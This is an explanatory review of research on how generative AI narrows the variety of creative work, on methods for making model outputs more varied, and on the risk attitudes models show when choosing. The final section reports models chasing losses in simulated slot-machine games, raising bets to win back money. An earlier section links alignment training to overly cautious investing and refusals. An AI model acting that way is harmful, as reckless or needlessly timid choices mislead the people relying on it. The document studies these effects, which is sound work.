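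Writers with low scores on the word-association test gained the most, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. With up to five ideas, the low scorers' novelty ratings rose by 10.7% and their usefulness ratings by 11.5%, which brought them level with the most creative writers.

The stories probably converged because writers stayed close to what GPT-4 suggested. Stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were about 5% more similar to its ideas than unaided stories were. All the ideas for a given topic came from one fixed prompt, and writers could not change it or reply. Stories might converge less when people write their own prompts.

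A meta-analysis suggests that people's creative work becomes modestly more similar when they use AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would be more like its peers than a randomly chosen unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, did not explain the finding.

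The effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. According to Dolan, the studies also included essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, which also showed a small loss of diversity. Some people's ideas stayed more alike in later tasks without AI. Both results come from only a few studies, and comparisons over time can reflect other changes in what people write and draw.

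### Is better average work worth some sameness?

For much everyday work, output with little variety is probably good enough. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that people working with AI significantly outperformed people working alone on creative tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, describes AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser, and suggests that it may suit organisations that want to raise the average quality of routine creative work. For example, a hotel needs a clear and pleasant description of its rooms, and it loses little if other hotels' descriptions are similar.

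The trade-off changes when only the best idea matters. Suppose unaided ideas have an average quality of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI-assisted ideas average 55 with a standard deviation of 7. Assume quality follows a bell curve and the ideas are independent.

| Number of ideas | Expected best, unaided | Expected best, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

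With these made-up numbers, the unaided group has the better top idea once there are about 13 ideas or more. Similarity puts the AI-assisted group further behind, because 100 similar ideas offer fewer than 100 separate chances of a breakthrough. A study described by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East found a similar split for ideas about reusing and recycling materials. Evaluators often rated the ideas of one person working with AI higher for overall quality than those of a crowd, but the crowd scored higher on novelty and produced most of the unusual ideas.

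Doshi and Hauser describe the result as a social dilemma because each writer gets better ratings by using AI, but everyone bears the loss of variety. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) uses game theory to argue that competition for attention among writers and advertisers can weaken this dilemma. For example, suppose an obvious slogan is worth 10 in total to the firms that share it, and an unusual slogan is worth 4 to a single firm. Two firms would both use the obvious slogan and get 5 each. If three firms shared it, each would get only 3.3, so one of them would do better to switch to the unusual one. Competition has this effect only where customers notice and reward the difference, which is less likely for school essays or internal reports.

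The trade-off also isn't fixed, because the tools could change. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving people ideas from varied AI personas reduced the convergence.

Ghafouri (2025) goes further in *The Variance Paradox* and argues that lower diversity could eventually lead to more novelty. AI first makes work within each field more uniform, and the standard forms and plainer language then make it easier for people to move ideas between fields and combine them in new ways. In one of Ghafouri's examples, a team working on Alzheimer's disease notices that an AI-generated compound shares part of its structure with a cancer drug, and so finds a link between the two diseases. Diversity would fall at first and recover later, but only if people actively select and combine AI outputs.

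The argument is plausible because many discoveries combine existing ideas from different fields. However, Ghafouri presents a framework with predictions but no new data. Ghafouri also accepts that too much convergence would destroy the material people need to recombine. The theory would be wrong if novelty fell and never recovered, or if it rose immediately. But Ghafouri doesn't say how long the initial decline should last, so a supporter could treat almost any continuing decline as the early phase.

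## What makes answers more varied without making them worse?

Developers and users can widen a model's range of answers through the prompt, through training, or by combining a post-trained model with the base model it came from. Prompting takes the least effort, and it works even with closed models whose temperature users can't change.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for several answers and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for five responses, sampled at random either from the full distribution or from its tails. In the tails version, every response must have a stated probability below 0.10.

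The method works because post-training sharpens the distribution over whole replies, partly through the raters' typicality bias. When the reply is a single joke, the most typical reply is the most typical joke, but even the most typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. In the earlier example of two equally good jokes, sharpening made the model tell one 92% of the time. If the user asks for two different jokes, almost any sensible reply contains both, and sharpening mainly affects their order. A user who then picks one at random gets each joke half the time.

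Zhang and colleagues argue that asking a model for a list produces a roughly even spread of related items, while asking for probabilities as well produces something closer to the distribution that the base model learned. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials was close to how often each state appears in a large body of training text.

The main tests of verbalized sampling covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. Its answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers to direct requests, measured by embeddings. One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". The three direct answers printed in the paper are all about a woman named Elara who vanishes. The three from verbalized sampling are about a friend who moves to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses during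 a song.

People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounted for nearly all of the gain for jokes, but most of the gain for poems and stories appeared only with the probabilities.

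Plain lists and the basic form of verbalized sampling both lowered the quality of creative writing somewhat, but less in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Asking the larger models to reason first, or to produce the list over several turns, removed the loss in quality. Very long lists made the answers worse, so the researchers collected their 30 answers in batches of five.

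### Do the stated probabilities matter?

Other researchers have confirmed that asking for several answers works. They have found much less evidence that the probabilities help.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o target distributions such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The average distance was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call. It was 0.03 both when the model wrote a list of example draws and when it stated probabilities.

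That test was easy because the model only had to restate a distribution given in the prompt. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the model had to estimate how Americans had answered. Requesting the whole distribution at once gave a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when the answers of 100 simulated respondents were combined.

In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues ran each of the 100 handwritten NoveltyBench prompts five times. GPT-5.1 gave five different answers to 15% of the prompts with ordinary requests and to 85% with verbalized sampling. The figure for human answers was 82%.

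Neither of these results shows an advantage over a plain list, and two direct comparisons found none. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the valid answers to simple questions when it listed up to 50 answers, but 84.3% when it also gave probabilities. Llama 8B did about equally well either way. In *Gacha Decoding* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and found that a plain list often beat every earlier method they tried. They suggest that their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 answers per prompt.

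These researchers were all promoting their own methods and used the plain list only as a baseline in both direct comparisons, so they had little reason to favour it. A plain request for different answers is a sensible first step. Probabilities still let the user adjust how varied the answers are. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the probability limit in the prompt produced more varied answers.

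### Adding a source of randomness

A model that lists several options must still choose one. When Geng and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 choose from its own list, it favoured options near the middle. Random token sampling does little to help when one token has nearly all the probability, so several methods add randomness another way.

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) have the model produce its own randomness by writing a random string, which it then uses to make a choice. A common strategy is to add up the numerical codes of the characters and take the remainder after dividing by the number of options. For example, suppose the model is choosing between rock (0), paper (1) and scissors (2), and writes "q7Zk". The character codes are 113, 55, 90 and 107, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the model plays scissors.

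The string doesn't have to be perfectly random. Suppose each character has a 70% chance of having an even code, independently of the others. The chance that the sum of n codes is even is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4^n

which is 70% for one character but 50.5% for five. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for any number of options. They also prove a related result for strings whose characters depend on one another, as a model's do.

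The tests covered five models and five tasks with stated probabilities, such as flipping a biased coin. The error fell by 51% to 99% in 24 of the 25 model-task pairs. The exception was one model's flips of a fair coin, which were already almost perfectly balanced.

The gains are less certain in open-ended tasks. With DeepSeek-R1 on the handwritten NoveltyBench prompts, string seeds raised the number of distinct answers out of eight from 4.70 to 6.19 and utility from 5.17 to 5.92. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 increased the number of distinct answers less, to 5.57, but utility slightly more, to 6.03.

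Tests by other researchers were less favourable. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), string seeds made Qwen3-8B's NoveltyBench answers slightly less varied and cut their quality score from 4.90 to 0.46. Misaki and Akiba had warned that small models may fail at the arithmetic. But Geng and colleagues compared four prompting methods on open-ended chat with the much larger Claude Opus 4.8, and the weakest was a version of string seeding in which the software supplied the string. String seeds therefore seem better suited to choosing among stated options than to producing new ones.

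Luo and colleagues designed their method, recoding-decoding, for long searches, as when a student looks for an essay topic. The software adds a random noun to the prompt, as in "Related to FOOD", and starts each new sentence with three random letters that begin a common word, which the model has to continue. Given a request for a world history topic, the noun "food" and the letters "Pas", the model might write "Pasta and the silk road". A second pass then corrects the grammar, which doubles the number of tokens the user pays for.

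Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to name five interesting battlefields 1,000 times. Ordinary requests produced only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, whereas recoding-decoding produced 1,307 from around the world. The relevance score fell only from 1.00 to 0.98, but a relevant answer can still be false or dull. They chose not to correct facts in the second pass because that tended to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones, so a student would need to check that an obscure battle took place.

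Geng and colleagues propose Gacha decoding, which randomises ideas instead of letters. The model first names the decisions that will shape the answer, such as the setting and main character of a story. It lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The same steps repeat for each remaining decision, with options that fit the choices so far. If the setting is ancient Rome, for example, the options for the main character might include a gladiator. The model writes the answer once every decision is settled.

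To control for quality, the researchers counted only answers that scored above 95% of the average for direct answers to the same prompt. With 128 answers per chat prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, the effective number of different answers was 10.6 when the model listed options for one decision at a time and did not make the choices itself. It fell to 7.6 when the model listed complete plans instead, and to 5.3 when the model made the choices. The method needs extra computation because the model lists options at every step before it starts the answer.

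### Rewarding variety during training

Training can make a model more varied without a special prompt. DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards each one by

reward = quality × diversity

where diversity is the share of the other answers that differ in meaning, according to a classifier. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug" and have a quality of 0.9, and the other two are unique and have a quality of 0.7. Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so it earns 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, while each unique joke earns 0.7. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so it now favours the unique jokes. A reward for quality alone would favour the bug jokes.

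Multiplying quality by diversity gives nonsense no reward for being different, because its quality is zero. It also removes the need to choose how many points of diversity are worth one point of quality.

The next table compares DARLING with the same kind of training for quality alone, and with DivPO, a version of DPO that trains the model toward the more unusual of its good answers. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model, here GPT-4o, picks the model's answers over a reference model's.

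| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| | DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING did best on both measures, but the diversity test isn't fully independent, because the classifier that rewarded diversity was trained on the same human labels as the one NoveltyBench uses to measure it. The printed examples also suggest a drawback that the scores don't capture. In one, a user asks for one website that sells leather wallets, without the model's reasoning. The original Llama 70B answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, the model names three different shops in four answers but adds a few lines of reasons each time.

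*Forty Shades of Blue* reports an outside test of DARLING on Qwen3-8B. With the training data that Li and colleagues recommend, DARLING raised average embedding diversity from 0.164 to 0.229 and left accuracy on general benchmarks almost unchanged. With a different data mix, diversity rose to 0.312 but accuracy fell by five points.

### Training a model to vary on request

DARLING makes a model more varied whether or not the user wants variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* proposes mode-conditioned training, called MoDA, which lets the user turn variety on and off. During training, the model answers each prompt six times under the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, and the model learns to give a different kind of answer in each. A user who wants one ordinary answer leaves the role out.

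Each answer gets one reward for quality and another for how far its meaning is from the nearest of the other five answers. If five of the six answers are identical, each of those five has a distance of zero from its nearest answer, even though its average distance from the others is above zero. Further penalties discourage tricks such as switching language or writing very long answers.

An answer earns the diversity reward only if its quality score reaches a threshold, which depends on five answers from the original model:

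threshold = lowest + α × (highest - average)

Suppose those five answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is then 2 + 0.5 × (8 - 5), or 3.5. A new answer that scores 4 earns the diversity reward even though it is worse than the original average of 5. The threshold excludes very bad answers but permits some loss of quality.

The NoveltyBench results show both outcomes.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
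|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 | 0.392 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.408 | 0.521 | 4.14 | 2.70 |

Diversity rose in all four cases, but quality fell in two of them, including the one where diversity rose most. The paper's headline result on Infinity-Chat is a 265% rise in diversity with higher accuracy. However, the paper measured diversity on answers with roles and accuracy on general benchmarks without them. The accuracy result shows that the model still works well without roles, but not that the varied answers are good.

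Some of the variety also looks shallow. When asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. After training, it named six different books, but four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*).

### Fine-tuning on varied answers

To match the variety of a particular group of people, developers can fine-tune the model on that group's answers. In the survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, about 3,000 examples were enough to bring every model's typical collision probability within 10% of the human figure.

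Smaller datasets can make things worse. Qwen3.5-2B began close to the human level, but early in training on a US survey its answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did. It recovered with more data. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the remaining error:

|C_model - C_human| ≤ √KL

Here C is the collision probability, and KL is the divergence between the human distribution and the model's. If KL is 0.01, the collision probabilities of the humans and the model can differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates a group closely enough must therefore be about as varied as that group, and the method offers no way to make it more varied.

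Ordinary fine-tuning can also narrow a model when the data contain only one answer per prompt. The training penalty keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that answer, even if others are just as good. Some newer methods, such as GEM and SED-SFT, change the penalty to preserve diversity. Raising the temperature also works better when a model keeps more probability on other valid answers. For example, if the most likely answer has a probability of 97%, a second valid answer has 1% and an invalid one has 2%, a temperature of 2 raises the second valid answer to 8% but the invalid one to 12%. If training for coverage had changed the starting probabilities to 94%, 5% and 1%, the same temperature would give the second valid answer 17% and the invalid one 8%.

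Skobelev and colleagues reached human levels of variety with the ordinary penalty, probably because their data contained many people's answers to each question. Where such data exist, a special penalty may be unnecessary.

### Combining a base model with an assistant

Base models write more varied text than assistants but are worse at following instructions. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes earlier systems that use both models to generate a single text. In a story, for example, the base model might supply an unexpected turn, and the assistant might keep the plot consistent with the user's request. These systems require the developer to run two models.

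*CreativeInstruct* trains a single assistant model to insert special tokens at points where it should write more like a base model, and to return to following instructions afterwards. In story-writing tests with five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, creativity improved and quality held steady.

Another approach combines the two models' weights. Jang and colleagues started from a base model and added different fractions of the weight changes from instruction tuning. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the target distributions was 0.20 with none of the changes, 0.46 with all of them, and 0.52 with the changes increased by a quarter. Removing all the changes restores the variety, but the model is then no longer tuned to follow instructions.

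A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of the assistant's layers to their base-model versions. In three model families, this method's answers to questions with many correct answers were the most varied, and nearly all were still correct. Restoring the same number of layers at the very start or end of the stack worked less well. The method also added to the gains from verbalized sampling.

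### Three tasks compared

A factual question, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, has one correct answer, so the user should ask it once, at a low temperature, and without numbered roles if the model has them. A list of five different years would contain at least four errors. If the model is wrong, it will probably give the same wrong answer every time. Asking again won't reveal the error, so the user has to check the answer against another source. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study in which, after alignment training, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA.

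Now suppose a company wants twenty names for a new coffee. A plain request for twenty different names suits this task, because the names are short and the model can see the earlier ones as it writes. One sign of failure is a list of near-copies, such as BrewNest and BeanNest. Another is that a competitor gets the same list. To test for this, the company can repeat the request in a new conversation and count how many names appear in both lists. If the number is m, a rough estimate of how many names the model is drawing from is

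20 × 20 / m

An overlap of 16 suggests a pool of 25 names, and an overlap of 2 suggests about 200. The formula assumes that every name is equally likely, so the estimate would be too low if a few names were much more likely than the rest. If the overlap is large, the company can add random nouns to the prompt, as Luo and colleagues do. Names that have nothing to do with coffee would be a sign of too much randomness.

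Asking for a list of twenty doesn't work well for short stories, because few complete stories fit into one reply. Geng and colleagues found that plain lists lost much of their advantage in creative writing. The writer can instead ask for ten settings, pick one with dice, ask for ten characters who belong in that setting, pick again, and then request the story. The result may still be the same plot in a new place. To check, the writer can generate ten stories this way and summarise each in one sentence without names or locations. If most of the summaries say that someone disappears and leaves a note, the dice have changed the settings and characters but not the plot. The random choices may also fit together badly. The best test for that is to have a reader compare the story with one from a direct request, without knowing which is which.

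## What risk attitudes do models show when they choose?

A model that produces varied outputs may still make cautious choices, so researchers have to test its attitude to risk by asking it to choose between safer and riskier options. In most such tests, models tend to choose the safer option, though the strength of this tendency depends heavily on the wording of the question and the kind of model.

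### How researchers measure a risk attitude

The simplest design is a lottery menu. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one from a survey of taxi drivers in Dhaka. Each of its ten questions offers a safe lottery that pays 8 or 6 and a risky one that pays 20 or 1. The chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first question and rises by ten percentage points each time. In the third question, the risky lottery's expected value overtakes the safe one's, at 6.7 against 6.6, so a risk-neutral person switches to the risky lottery there. The more risk-averse a person is, the later they switch.

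Portfolio tests describe each option by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary around the average. A researcher can vary both numbers across hundreds of pairs to estimate how much extra return it takes for a model to choose a riskier option.

In sequential tasks, such as steering a drone through wind, the model gets information gradually and isn't told the odds. These tasks are closer to the work of an AI agent, but they make it harder to distinguish a risk-seeking model from one that has misjudged the risk.

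A further design lets the model choose between answering a question and abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A risk-neutral model that has a probability p of being right should answer when p - c(1 - p) is above zero, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a risk-neutral model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A risk-averse model has a higher cutoff, about 90% with the CARA utility function u(x) = -exp(-0.5x), where x is the number of points. If there is no penalty, answering is always best.

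This design's weakness is that models can be wrong about their own accuracy. A model that is 95% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will answer too often and look risk-seeking, although it is only overconfident. Varying the penalty helps a little. Raising it from 1 point to 9 should move a risk-neutral model's cutoff from 50% confidence to 90%. A model that answers the same questions at both penalties is probably ignoring the penalty.

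### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster ran the most detailed portfolio test, in June 2026. Their twelve models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, but not the strongest models of the time, and in the main test each model had to reply at once with a single letter. The portfolios had expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations between 10% and 55%. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at

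V = μ - β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive β means risk aversion, and zero means that only the expected return matters.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a nearly fourfold difference. For a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the formula predicts that Qwen 3 8B would accept a standard deviation of 35% if the expected return rose to 11.1%, while Ministral 3 8B would require 15.2%. Two clients who ask the same question could therefore get quite different portfolios from different companies' models.

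The models almost never made obvious mistakes. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model ranked it first after Buchanan and Foster averaged the results from the two orders of presentation. The models also rarely gave circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent on this test, scoring 0.857 out of 1.

The models were much less reliable when an irrelevant detail changed, such as the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models the same pairs of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of pairs in which the higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs in which the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Position therefore matters most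 in close decisions, when people are most likely to want advice.

Adding a bad option also shifted the models' choices. Suppose a model faces portfolios A and B, and the researchers add a portfolio C that is worse than both. The odds of A against B should stay the same. Buchanan and Foster scored each model with

score = 2 / (1 + k)

where k is the factor by which those odds changed, in either direction. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to the ideal score of 1, with 0.92. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, which corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15. Such a change can leave the favourite in place, for example if the odds fall from 150 to 1 down to 10 to 1. If the two portfolios start out nearly level, it can easily reverse the choice.

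The estimates of β also depend on wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open models with a compact layout, and again with slightly different words, such as "select" instead of "choose".

| Model | β, original wording | β, compact layout | β, different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
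| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |

Ministral is the most risk-averse model only with the original wording. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse to almost risk-neutral when the same numbers appear in a more compact format. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 8B hardly change. Every estimate stays above zero, so the finding that these models are risk-averse is fairly solid, but their order and the size of the gaps between them are not.

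### Six models and 100 people in three tasks

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, used sequential tasks and tried to separate what a model believes from what it does. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, with 100 trials per model in each of three tasks, and gave the same tasks to 100 people.

In the triage task, a simulated patient's vital signs change over 9 to 12 steps. The model rates the danger to the patient from 0 to 100 and then assigns an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (not urgent). In the investment task, the model sees the recent prices of three assets, rates the market's risk and divides its money among the assets. In the drone task, the model steers a drone across a small grid with walls and a hidden wind, and afterwards rates how dangerous the environment was.

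The danger rating stands for the model's belief. If two models both rate a patient's danger at 70, but one assigns level 2 and the other assigns level 3, the second is taking more risk on the same stated belief. If they had rated the danger at 80 and 50, the different decisions might reflect only different beliefs. Sun and colleagues sorted decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), and fitted a curve showing the expected category at each danger rating. The average height of the curve is the model's risk attitude score.

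Most models behaved consistently within a task. At similar levels of stated danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same kind of decision at least 99% of the time. Grok 4 was the least consistent, doing so 66% of the time in triage.

Five of the models also kept the same order in all three tasks. From most to least cautious, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the most cautious of all six in triage and investment but the most aggressive in the drone task.

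### Is it a stable trait?

Sun and colleagues conclude that risk attitude is a stable property of most of the models they tested. They support this with Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. They report a W of 1.00 (p = 0.017), but they leave out Grok 4. With Grok 4 included, the published rankings give a W of about 0.62 (p ≈ 0.10), which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

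The agreement among the other five models is too close to put down to luck, even though dropping a model after seeing its results is normally a bad sign. If the five were ranked at random on each task, all three rankings would match about once in 14,400 attempts. Being free to drop any one of the six models raises that chance to at most one in 2,400.

The exception matters more for anyone who wants to use the result. A company that had tested Grok 4 only on triage and investment would have concluded that it was the most cautious of the six models, and would have been badly wrong about its drone decisions. The only warning would have been Grok 4's erratic triage decisions. One reversal among six models is too little evidence to estimate how common such reversals are.

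The reversal may also come from the drone task. The task measures caution by comparing up and down moves with forward moves made while the wind is blowing. But the wind pushes the drone forwards or backwards along its route, so moving up or down doesn't correct for it. Some of those moves may be detours around walls, in which case the task measures route-finding as well as caution.

The stable order of the other five may instead reflect consistent differences in how they use the rating scale, which would look like consistent attitudes to risk. If one model habitually rates danger at 80 where others rate it at 60, but acts just as they do, it will appear to take more risk at any given rating in every task. In triage, the scoring also penalises a missed emergency more than a false alarm, so an agent that simply maximised its average score would lean towards urgency too.

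Sun and colleagues found that the models' scores fell within a narrow part of the human range, and they suggest that alignment training pulls models towards the average preferences of the people who rated their answers. Part of the difference would be expected from sample size alone, because if scores follow a bell curve, six people picked at random span only about half the range that 100 people do. The study also didn't compare any model before and after alignment, so it can't show that alignment caused the narrowing.

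### Does alignment make models more cautious?

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) first tested 30 models available in late 2023. Each model could invest any part of $10 in an asset with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average investment ranged from $0.71 for Llama 2 70B to the full $10 for a small model, Baichuan-Vicuna 7B. Models that more often refused to describe their own attitude to risk also invested less, which suggests that the training behind the refusals might make models cautious with money too.

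To test this idea, they fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on about 180 pairs of good and bad answers meant to teach it to be harmless, helpful and honest. They also trained separate models on each value.

| Model | Average investment out of $10 |
|---|---|
| Before training | $6.98 |
| Harmless only | $5.00 |
| Helpful only | $4.98 |
| All three values | $1.82 |

The model trained on all three values called itself risk-averse 98% of the time. It was also more cautious than the original model when dividing money between a US share index fund and a Treasury note. It put 4% into shares when given figures from past recessions, compared with 43% for the original model, and 35% when given figures from other periods, compared with 54%. Telling it to love risk did not eliminate the difference.

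These effects are large, but the experiment has weaknesses. The combined model had about three times as many training examples as each of the others, so its greater caution could come from more training of any kind. Ouyang and colleagues didn't include a model trained on the same number of neutral examples, which would have helped to settle this. The investment question is also a poor test of how risk-averse a model is. The bet has an expected gain of zero, so anyone even slightly risk-averse should invest nothing, and anyone who likes risk should invest everything. The model trained only to be harmless invested exactly $5 every time, which looks more like a tendency to pick the middle amount than a moderate attitude to risk.

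They also argue that alignment makes models too pessimistic about business investment. Each model read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether spending would rise or fall, on a scale from -1 to 1. The average prediction fell from 0.124 before training to 0.001 after training on all three values. But both "no change" and "no information" counted as zero, so the trained model may have declined to predict. Even if it did predict, a forecast expresses a belief about what a company will do, not a preference for safe options.

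Newer work suggests that the effect depends on the kind of training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted several utility functions to models before and after post-training and found that their risk profiles differed. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with people and with an ideal agent that always maximises its expected payoff. Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before they answer, came close to that ideal, and comparisons between paired open models suggested that training in mathematics was a key reason. Training on examples of harmless and honest answers may therefore make a model avoid fair bets, while training on mathematics may make it calculate their value. Results from one small model are not enough to conclude that alignment in general makes models risk-averse.

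### When models predict other people's choices

Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to play people who had taken lottery surveys in four cities. Each prompt gave one respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked the model to choose as that person would. This measures how cautious the models expect people to be, which may differ from how cautious the models are when choosing for themselves.

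Song and colleagues described attitudes with constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1-r) / (1 - r)

Here r is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for a more risk-averse one. Doubling every prize doubles the certainty equivalent under this function, unlike under CARA.

| City | People, r | GPT-4o, r | o1-mini, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
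| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

On the Dhaka menu, a respondent with an r of 0.31 switches to the risky lottery at the fourth question, and one with an r of 0.83 switches at the sixth. The gap is wider in Sydney, where one lottery offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5. At each group's average r, a real respondent would have swapped that lottery for a guaranteed 7.3, o1-mini's imagined respondent for 5.6, and GPT-4o's for only 1.7.

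Song and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and o1-mini are generally more risk-averse than people. GPT-4o was more risk-averse in all four cities, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than people in Hong Kong. That exception matters somewhat because 997 of the roughly 1,300 respondents were from Hong Kong.

Writing the prompts for Hong Kong and Nanjing in Chinese moved the models' answers further from the real ones. GPT-4o's estimate of risk aversion in Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95, while the true figure was 0.13. The lotteries and respondents were the same, so the change of language alone caused the increase.

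### Gambling and loss chasing

A model's own reasoning can also lead it to take larger risks. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played slot-machine games. In some games the models could choose their bet sizes, and some prompts gave them a goal. The researchers then searched the models' replies for signs of loss chasing, which means betting more to win back earlier losses.

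Loss-chasing language became more common in five of the six models when they could vary their bets, and in all six when they had a goal. Longer games give models more losses to write about, so replies immediately after a loss are better evidence. Letting models vary their bets raised the share of these replies with loss-chasing language by 4.8 to 17.7 percentage points in five models, and giving them a goal raised it in four. In some replies right after a loss, the model made recovering its original money the new aim and used that to justify a much larger bet.

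The search only counted words, so it could flag a model that wrote about recovering its losses but placed a small bet. The researchers also drew up the list of phrases from one Llama model's replies, so the search may have missed other models' ways of saying the same thing.

Still, loss chasing is hard to reconcile with the risk attitudes that portfolio tests assume. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion bets the same amount after a loss as before it, because its wealth doesn't affect its choices. One with constant relative risk aversion bets less as its wealth falls. If an agent raises its bets after losing, its risk attitude depends on its recent results. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a similar pattern in people, who tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they are trying to avoid a loss. A model that seems cautious in a single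 portfolio question could therefore still bet recklessly late in a long game.
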